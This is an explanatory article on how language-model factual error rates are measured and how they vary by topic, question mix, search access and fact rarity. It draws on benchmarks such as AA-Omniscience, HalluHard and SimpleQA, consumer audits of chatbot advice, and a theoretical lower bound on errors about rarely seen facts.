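# Is language model inaccuracy predictable by topic, and how should accuracy be judged across domains?

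## What does it mean to say that a language model is inaccurate?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some of those answers are false. Some people call the models useless because they go wrong without warning. Others reply that the errors occur in known areas, so a user who knows those areas can work around them. For example, a model that invents a stranger's birthday will hardly ever get a country's capital wrong. Many other people simply trust the answers on every topic. Settling the disagreement takes figures, which are easy to misread. One model can have an error rate of 20% and a "hallucination rate" of 50% on the same test, and both figures can be correct.

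### How a model produces an answer

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the model gives a probability to every word that might follow, and training adjusts the model so that the word that did follow gets a higher probability next time. To answer a question, the model treats the question as the text so far, computes probabilities for the next word in the same way, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

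Pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). A model therefore produces true sentences and fluent false ones by the same procedure, and they look alike. Later training reduces the number of false ones but does not eliminate them. Models also usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, they got three different titles, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a statistical term, another an investment fund and the third a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

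Those are failures of recall. Researchers call an answer closed-book when the model works only from what it learned in training. Many chatbots can also search the web or read documents the user supplies. The retrieved passages become part of the text that the model continues, so it can take the fact from them instead of recalling it.

A model that is weak at answering from memory can be strong at answering with a search engine. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality tests from Google, ran the same models on a closed-book test and on a test with search. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31% of the closed-book questions and 73% of the search questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63% and 64%. The two tests use different questions, and the researchers filtered each set for difficulty in its own way, so Claude's 42-point gain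 doesn't measure the benefit of search. But Claude trailed Gemini by more than 30 points on the closed-book test and led it by 9 on the search test, which shows that a closed-book score is a poor guide to how well a model answers when it can look things up.

Language models also make errors when they can search the web. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for real ChatGPT use with web access. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of individual claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. How often o3 is wrong therefore depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses.

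### Four kinds of reply

Many tests use short questions with a single answer because they avoid that ambiguity. The testers write down the answer they hold to be correct, called the reference answer, and a grader (a person or, increasingly, another model) marks each reply against it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses four marks. The paper illustrates these with a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, for which the reference answer is 24.8.

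- A reply of "24.8" is correct.
- A reply of "25" is partly correct: accurate, but not at the level of detail the question asked for.
- A reply of "28.0" is wrong, since it contradicts the reference answer.
- A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source is an abstention.

The borders between correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are somewhat arbitrary conventions. Under the same grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. A statement of ignorance followed by two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right.

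### One set of replies, five measures

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 600 correctly, 40 partly correctly and 200 wrongly, and it abstains on 160. All the common measures are calculated from those four counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions = 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions = 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Accuracy when attempted | correct ÷ (correct + partly correct + wrong) = 600 ÷ 840 | 71% |
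| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (partly correct + wrong + abstained) = 200 ÷ 400 | 50% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions = 100 × 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40 |

A model's accuracy and error rate can add up to less than 100%, because it can decline to answer. A model with 60% accuracy may have got the other 40% of questions wrong or declined to answer them. OpenAI reports an example from SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

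Accuracy when attempted leaves out the questions a model declines to answer, so it can be high even when the model answers few questions. On the closed-book test of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and got about half of the rest right, so its accuracy over all the questions was 16%.

The Omniscience Index is meant to combine both sides in one number. It gives a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats the zero for abstaining only when *p* is above one half. That threshold doesn't suit every use. Kalai and colleagues give a more general rule. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of 3 requires *p* to be above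 75%. They argue that the penalty should reflect the harm an error does, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rank oddly high on the index by abstaining on every question. It would score 0, which in November 2025 would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Which model ranks first still depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis now calls the index the Net Score. At the start of November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page showed Gemini 4 Carbon with the best Net Score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

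### How people misread the hallucination rate

In the example, one reply in five is wrong, even though the hallucination rate is 50%. This rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions, among the 400 questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It doesn't measure how often the model fails to answer correctly. A model with 950 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 5 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 90% and an error rate of 4.5%.

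One example of this confusion came in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Flash recorded a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reproduced a social media post whose author asked whether one could "actually use this for anything serious", but the article correctly warned that the figure did not mean 91% of the model's answers were false. Artificial Analysis put the model's accuracy at 54%, which leaves 46% of questions without a correct answer. The model gave a wrong answer to 91% of those, or about 42% of all questions. That is still a lot, even on a closed-book test built to be hard, but it is less than half of 91%.

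Journalists also misstate the definition of hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which together imply that about 41% of its replies were wrong (88% of the 47% that were not correct). The article described the hallucination rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which taken literally would be 100% for every model.

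Researchers add to the confusion by using "hallucination rate" for different fractions. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which would give 20% in the example. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which gives 200 ÷ 840, or 24%. They also propose limiting "hallucination" to output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. Under that definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but hasn't hallucinated. The distinction helps developers look for the cause of an error, but readers who want to know whether an answer is true don't need it. The error rate is the most useful measure for them, and "hallucination rate" is best reserved for Artificial Analysis' measure.

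### An overall error rate depends on the mix of questions

A language model's overall error rate does not show how its error rate varies between domains, meaning subject areas such as law or medicine. A test or a user's workload mixes questions from several domains, and the overall rate is the average of the domain error rates, each weighted by that domain's share of the questions.

If a model errs on 2% of questions in one domain and 40% in another, the overall error rate a user sees depends on how many questions they ask in each. A user who asks 90% of their questions in the easy domain and 10% in the hard one will see an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A colleague who asks 40% in the easy domain and 60% in the hard one will see 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%. They will judge the same model differently, the first as pretty good and the second as hopeless. Even for the first user,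 about 70% of the errors come from the hard domain, which accounts for only 10% of the questions.

The weights can even reverse a comparison between models. A better model, with error rates of 1% and 30%, would have an overall error rate of 18.4% on the 40/60 mix, about three times the worse model's 5.8% on the 90/10 mix.

Something similar happened in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis revised its test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly by removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

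The same issue lies behind a dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that a Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, rejected the study partly because its questions came from SimpleQA and did not resemble what people search for. The objection has some force, because SimpleQA's makers kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, which raises the failure rate. The study therefore doesn't establish the failure rate on ordinary searches, which is not necessarily low.

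### Calibration, of models and of people

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident.

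Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and labels each one "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell which answers to reject. A model with very little knowledge can also be well calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

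The same standard applies to what people claim about models. "Chatbots get the law wrong" is a kind of forecast that one can check against the error rate on legal questions. Someone who hears "50% hallucination rate" and expects 500 wrong answers in a thousand, when there are 200, is far too pessimistic. Expecting too few errors is probably more common in daily use. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes that the basic experience of using a chatbot encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct.

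Knowing the overall error rate only partly solves the problem. The user with the 90/10 mix who applies the overall rate of 5.8% to every answer will have the right estimate for the whole workload but the wrong one for each domain. In the easy domain, they will expect almost three times as many errors as there are. In the hard domain, they will expect about one answer in seventeen to be wrong, when two in five actually are.

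## How much do error rates differ from topic to topic?

A user could avoid that mistake by looking up the error rate in each domain, but such figures are scarce. The largest multi-domain test ranks models within each domain and doesn't show which domain is hardest. Audits of consumer chatbots often cover a single topic and use different scoring methods. The best evidence comes from a 2026 test of the same models in law, research, medicine and programming. Without web search, several models did about 40 percentage points worse in medicine than in law, but with search, one of them did slightly better in medicine.

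### A test that ranks models, not domains

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose them partly for their economic importance, since together they account for 44% of US wages.

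An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the system narrowed the question to a case decided in 2020 by the Privy Council, a court of final appeal for some Commonwealth countries. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so they also tried each one on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

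Among the 36 models tested in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, which GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both reached. GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong, and Grok 4 about 39%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but answered only about 31% wrong, which gave it the best Omniscience Index.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so an engineer who chose a model by overall rank would have passed over it for several that did worse in that domain.

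These results help readers choose a model for a domain, but they don't show whether models make more errors in law than in health, because the published chart rescales the scores within each domain. The best model in a domain appears in green and the worst in red, whatever their actual scores. If the best score were 40 in health and 5 in law, both would appear in the same green.

A domain score also depends on both knowledge and caution. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues attributed Anthropic's overall lead to a low hallucination rate, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Claude may therefore have ranked first in law because it knew more law than its rivals, or because it more often declined to answer when it didn't know.

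Even the unscaled scores would need careful interpretation, because the rules for writing questions differed between domains. In most domains a question could not depend on the text of a particular source, but law questions could ask about specific sections of a statute, since lawyers need to know them. A low score in law might therefore reflect the difficulty of remembering section numbers. Many of the sources also come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the law score is weak evidence of accuracy on, for example, Brazilian law.

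Readers can't easily work out the domain error rates themselves, because the researchers released just 600 of the questions, an average of 100 per domain and 14 per topic. They warn that this is too few for reliable results by domain.

The newest edition has the same limitation, because Artificial Analysis still rescaled the scores within each domain on its November 2026 results page, which covers the revised test. The overall scores show how quickly results go out of date. In September 2026, just before the revision, Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' original test, up from a best of 39% ten months earlier. The best index had risen from 4.8 to 44, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in first place. None of the three models that led a domain in November 2025 was still near the top, so that list of domain leaders is outdated.

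### Personal finance has several error rates

Field audits, which test consumer chatbots on questions like those the public asks, publish error rates. Several have covered personal finance, and their error rates differ widely.

Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, reported that ChatGPT gave wrong or misleading answers to 35% of financial questions in a test by Investing in the Web, a website that analyses brokers. Another website, The College Investor, checked Google's AI Overviews on 100 financial searches and judged 43 inaccurate or misleading, according to Good Money Guide. The British site Investing Insiders reported that 70% of answers were incorrect for questions about major life events and expenses, such as a first home or a car.

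The error rate in The College Investor's test depends heavily on what counts as an error. Its 100 searches produced 43 faulty summaries, but only 12 were completely incorrect, so the rate is 43% by the broader definition and 12% by the narrower one. One of the 12 answered "Yes" to the question of whether you can opt out of car insurance, which could get a driver into serious trouble. The other 31 were misleading or left out something important. For example, a summary of how credit cards work made little mention of interest, which makes it a poor explanation but not a false one.

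Whether we use the 43% or the 12% figure for finance affects how it compares with other topics. The study of AI Overviews that The Decoder reported found about one answer in ten wrong on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The 12% is the fairer figure to compare with this, because SimpleQA asks for a single fact, so an answer can hardly fail by leaving out useful context. Those two rates are close, whereas using the 43% would suggest that Google's summaries are four times as unreliable on finance as on general knowledge. Even the fairer comparison is rough, since Google may have changed the product between the two tests.

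The 70% figure has a different problem. Investing Insiders found that answers about mortgages and deposits often used American data, even when the prompt asked for British figures. Those errors could lead a British first-time buyer to plan badly, but an American who asked the same questions might have got good answers. The site also said that answers to this group of questions were worse than others in its test, so 70% is not its error rate for finance as a whole.

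The websites behind these three tests publish financial information, and chatbots compete with them for readers. That is a reason to check the questions and the marking before repeating the headline, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

An audit that covers several topics at once avoids some of these difficulties, because the same people mark all the answers. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools, on subjects including personal finance, law, health and diet, consumer rights and travel. It concluded that the tools gave inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. If the 40 questions were spread evenly over five topics, each topic would have only eight, and one more wrong answer would raise a tool's error rate on that topic by 12.5 percentage points. A separate test, described in Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?*, put 15 common questions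 on personal finance to five chatbots. Asking more questions on one topic gives a steadier error rate for that topic, but a test of a single topic can't show how error rates differ between topics.

### When users decide what counts as a failure

Audits rely on guesses about what the public asks, whereas *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected real requests. For two weeks, 26 college students in the United States used a browser extension to submit their ChatGPT conversations, along with a note of what they had wanted and how it had gone. This produced 194 conversations that the researchers could analyse. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or satisfaction rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal.

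By that standard, 31.6% of the conversations about academic research failed (12 of 38), as did 29.0% of those about coursework (18 of 62) and 21.7% of those about personal and everyday matters (13 of 60). None of the 16 conversations about careers and jobs failed.

These figures count failures of all kinds, not only factual errors. In the largest group, 15 of the 45, ChatGPT misunderstood the request and answered a different question. Factual error was the main problem in only 7, less than 4% of all the conversations. The true number is certainly higher, because students can report only the errors they notice. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 but said that about a tenth of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate.

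The students' standards also differed between domains. A student doing research may need claims they can verify and sources they can cite. One student complained that ChatGPT had given some section numbers from an older edition of a text, an error that would matter little in a casual chat. ChatGPT may therefore have failed more often at research because students expected more of its answers, even if those answers were no less accurate.

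The gap between domains is small in absolute terms, since four fewer failures in research would have brought its failure rate below that of personal use. The kind of request made at least as much difference as the domain. Coding conversations failed 32% of the time, compared with about 12% for conversations that asked for planning or advice. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed more often than single exchanges (30% compared with 12%), but probably much of that gap exists because people ask again when the first answer is bad.

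Together, the studies count such different things that their percentages have little in common:

| Study | Questions | Product | What counted against it | Result and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in the Web, in Davis | Financial questions from the website's researchers | ChatGPT | Wrong or misleading answers | 35% |
| The College Investor, in Good Money Guide | 100 searches on financial topics | Google AI Overviews | Inaccurate or misleading summaries, including those with important omissions | 43%, with 12% completely incorrect |
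| Investing Insiders | The website's questions on major life events and purchases in the UK | AI tools | Incorrect answers | 70%, often with US figures in place of UK ones |
| Which? | 40 common consumer questions on several topics | Six AI tools | Inaccurate, unclear or risky advice | Some advice that could prove costly |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Students' own requests | ChatGPT | The student's goal not met | 23%, with a factual error as the main problem in 4% |

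A ranking of topics by these results would mostly reflect who wrote the questions and how strictly they marked the answers. It would put British house-buying at the bottom and student coursework near the top.

### What happens when testers keep only hard questions

Laboratory tests usually have clearer marking rules than field audits, but many use questions chosen because models get them wrong. Choosing questions this way helps when comparing models but can invalidate comparisons between domains.

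Limiting a test to hard questions can hide differences in error rates between topics. Suppose testers draft 1,000 questions on geography and 1,000 on law, and a model gets 5% of the geography questions and 20% of the law questions wrong. To make the test harder, the testers keep only the questions that a second model failed, 50 in geography and 200 in law. The first model gets 30 of those 50 geography questions and 120 of those 200 law questions wrong. Its error rate is now 60% in both domains, although on the full set of questions it was four times as high in law as in geography.

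The selection can also reverse the ranking of subjects. If the testers want 200 questions in each domain, they must keep drafting geography questions until they have 150 more that the second model fails. The easiest way to find them is to ask about increasingly obscure villages and rivers. Geography could then appear to be the harder subject, even though people asking ordinary questions would see far fewer errors there.

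AA-Omniscience, like SimpleQA, went through a filter of this kind. Its error rates are for the questions that remained, and they are much higher than a user should expect from everyday questions in the same domains. The October 2026 revision filtered the set again. Most scores fell on Artificial Analysis' new set, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46.

Changing the grader affects scores less than changing the marking rules. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable model for checking answers in its tests. Most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The College Investor's error rate falls by 31 points if one stops counting misleading or incomplete answers as errors.

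### One procedure, four domains

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a usable comparison. It tests the same models in law, research, medicine and programming, and reports the unscaled results for each.

Each conversation in HalluHard starts with a prepared question, and a second model reads the exchange and writes two natural follow-up questions. The tested model therefore replies three times, and it must cite a source for its factual claims. In law, research and medicine, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each reply and reads the cited sources, including the full text of papers where possible. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The judge checks up to 1,500 claims per model in each domain.

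A true claim can fail this test. For example, a correct description of a drug fails if the guideline the model cites never mentions the drug. The rates therefore measure how many claims are unsupported, which is probably well above the number that are false.

Programmers seldom cite sources for code, so in programming the judge instead looks at the whole reply and fails it if it contains an invented software package, function or argument.

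The table gives the failure rates, in percent, for some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested, all from 2025:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
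| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

All 15 model configurations without search failed less often in law than in research or medicine, by at least 18 points. They include small and large models from six developers, so the pattern isn't specific to one company's training.

The programming error rates can't be compared with the others because they are measured per reply, not per claim. A long reply with thirty function calls fails if one of them is invented, which raises the rate, but a function that exists and does the wrong thing passes, which lowers it. Claude Opus 4.5's rates of 26% in programming and 45% in law therefore can't be used to tell which kind of work it does more reliably. The headline figure of about 30% for Claude with search has the same problem, since it averages three rates per claim with one rate per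 reply.

Law was easier than medicine for language models in this test, but the difference may partly reflect where the questions came from. Most of the legal questions came from an existing research collection, and some are a familiar type of bar exam problem, such as whether a witness may testify that a defendant had talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The medical questions resemble written exams on published clinical guidelines. Fan and colleagues based the research questions on abstracts of scientific papers, and deliberately took half of the abstracts from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The gap between research and law might have been much smaller if they had used only famous papers or had asked about obscure local ordinances.

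In research, the models usually cited papers that exist but credited them with details they don't contain. Without search, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 84% had content that the source didn't support. Search cut these to 7% and 30%. For GPT-5.2, search cut faulty references from 28% to 6% and unsupported content from 74% to 52%. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so some of their apparent weakness in science comes from difficulty opening files.

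The judge is another possible source of distortion. Fan and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two human annotators on about 120 claims. The annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the judge agreed with their consensus 88% of the time. That is decent, but all of the claims came from the research domain, and the judge may be stricter or more lenient with court rulings and clinical guidelines. Such a difference could account for a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 40.

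### How far the order changes with the model

Apart from law's advantage, the order of domains varies more from model to model. Research and medicine were nearly tied, with research worse in seven of the 15 closed-book configurations and medicine worse in eight. Programming had a lower failure rate than law in 13 of the 15. The two DeepSeek models failed more often in programming than in law, by 19 points for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The domains had different marking rules, but these can't explain the reversal because they were the same for every model.

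Newer and larger models also improve by different amounts in different domains. From GPT-5-nano to the full-size GPT-5, the failure rate fell by about 25 percentage points in law and by less than 3 in medicine. From GPT-5 to its successor GPT-5.2, it fell by 6 points in law and 20 in medicine. The small improvement in medicine in the first comparison therefore did not predict the improvement in the second.

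The choice of model can matter more than the domain. GPT-5-nano failed on 77% of its claims in law, its better subject, which is higher than the 75% failure rate of GPT-5.2 with thinking in research, its worst. Reasoning settings can also matter. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed 46% of the time without reasoning and 26% at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting tested.

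Error rates also change over the course of a conversation, and the direction depends on the domain. In law, research and medicine, failures became more common in later replies. The models' earlier mistakes remained in the conversation, and the models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first replies. In programming, failures became rarer, apparently because the conversations moved from building something to fixing one function. The gaps between domains therefore depend on whether first or third replies are compared.

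Web search changed the order of the domains most. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was 41 points higher in medicine than in law without search, but 4 points lower with it, and all four domains were then between 29% and 33%. GPT-5.2 with thinking also improved greatly in medicine and research, but its domains kept their order, and its failure rate in law rose slightly, from 34% to 36%. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which they think explains part of the difference. Whether medicine is a weak domain therefore depends on the model and on whether it can search.

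Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether the domain itself mattered. They wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things in the arts, geography, history, research and science, with 50 questions in each group. For the arts and research, they used the same question templates for little-known real artworks and papers as for fictional ones. They saw no clear dependence on domain, but the models struggled markedly more with the little-known real items than with the fictional ones, for which they more often abstained.

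The experiment is small and doesn't cover law or medicine. It also doesn't measure error rates on ordinary questions, which could still differ by domain because some domains contain more obscure facts than others. But it suggests that a model that does badly on questions about little-known research papers might do just as badly on questions about little-known paintings.

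## Why do models get some facts wrong more often than others?

A model is more likely to be wrong when a question is about an obscure fact, contains a false assumption, is in a less-used language, requires a citation or an exact figure, or has an answer that has changed over time. None of these features is limited to one subject, and a topic is risky to the extent that its questions have them. The theory is best developed for obscurity, and includes a proof that a model with no training beyond pretraining must get some rare facts wrong.

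### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can work out some facts it has never read. For example, it can give the past tense of an unfamiliar English verb, because most verbs follow a rule. No such rule predicts birthdays, so a model that hasn't read someone's birthday can only guess. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

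The researchers proved a lower bound on errors of this kind. It applies to base models, which have finished pretraining but had no later training. On facts with no pattern, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof makes these assumptions:

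- Each question has one correct answer, which is a random pick from a fixed set (365 dates, for birthdays) and has no connection with the answers to other questions.
- The training text contains no errors. Wherever a question appears, either the correct answer or "I don't know" follows.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Questions come up as often in use as in the training text, so Einstein's birthday comes up far more often than a shopkeeper's.

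Real training text contains errors and states facts in many different ways. The researchers expect both to raise a model's error rate, so a lower bound on that rate would still hold.

The argument starts by estimating how many questions concern facts that never appeared in training. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't mention that birthday. The next birthday question is in almost the same position as the removed statement, so there is about a 20% chance that the model has never seen the answer. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the number of once-seen facts to indicate how many facts are missing. The model may well remember the once-seen birthdays.

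The researchers then imagine using the model to sort true statements from false ones in a test where half are true and half are random falsehoods. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364, because each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The model can't tell the true date from the false ones for a birthday it has never seen, so it sorts about half of the statements about those birthdays wrongly. These statements make up 20% of the test, so the model gets about 10% of the whole test wrong.

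Finally, the researchers show that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting test, which brings the figure back to 20%. If the model accepts a false date as true, it gives that date enough probability to write it sometimes. If it rejects true dates, the argument relies on calibration. Suppose the true dates it rejects make up 20% of the statements in the training text. A calibrated model also gives about 20% of its probability to dates it rejects. Each rejected date has a probability of at most 1 in 364, so the one true date for each person can account for very little of the 20%, and nearly all the rest goes to false dates.

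The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the once-seen share, *W* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − *δ*, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. With only a million examples, the bound would be under 8%, so the rule of thumb works only with a lot of training text. A calibrated model can provably get its error rate down to about *s*, so the bound can't be raised by much.

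A model makes no errors if it abstains whenever it lacks the fact. But it then says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes *δ* large and brings the bound to zero or below. Pretraining discourages abstaining because it rewards a model for imitating the text, though later training can encourage it. OpenAI's extreme example is a program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. The bound therefore explains how errors on rare facts arise in pretraining, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the chatbots that people use.

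It also explains little about facts that are partly predictable. A surname often hints at nationality, for instance, so a model should guess unfamiliar people's nationalities more accurately than their birthdays. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, discusses an earlier version of the bound that assumes all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and a weaker version that allows some to be more likely than others by a limited factor.

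Other errors have causes besides missing facts. When OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably in part because models receive words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with separate sets of questions for wrong or outdated knowledge and for missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 14% on the first set and 6% on the second. The sets also differ in difficulty, but the result is a reason not to attribute every error to gaps in the training text.

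### How often a fact appears

The proof is about facts that never appear in training. Among facts that do appear, the more frequent ones are easier for models to get right. Most companies keep their training text private, so outsiders can't count how often it mentions a fact. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LMEnt* by training 12 small models on English Wikipedia, in which they had labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities.

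They then asked the models questions such as which television network *Funny or Die Presents* airs on. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of the number that mention either one and the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. The models answered about 7% of all the questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models did better on facts that appear in at least 100 passages and hardly any better on rarer ones. Even the largest was much smaller than current models, so this doesn't show that size never helps with rare facts.

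Many studies use Wikipedia page views to measure how well known something is. Page views can separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which obscure subjects a model has read more about. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with the number of mentions in the published training text of OLMo, an open model. For 2,000 entities, the average rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That figure is partly due to the sample, which combined the most-mentioned entities with the least-mentioned. Among the least-mentioned alone, the correlation was only 0.10.

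### Stored but hard to recall

A model can store a fact and still get it wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded (stored) such a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, then had it complete the statement or answer a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the text: two wordings of a direct question (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two of the reverse question (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). It answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its answers were right, excluding any the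 grader couldn't mark right or wrong.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly. When they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering ("thinking"), they still failed on 11% to 12%.

The scoring makes some of this gap inevitable. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four to know it, so a model that stumbles on one reverse question fails. Comparing popular facts with rare ones avoids the problem, because the same rules apply to both. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent, compare facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth:

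| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
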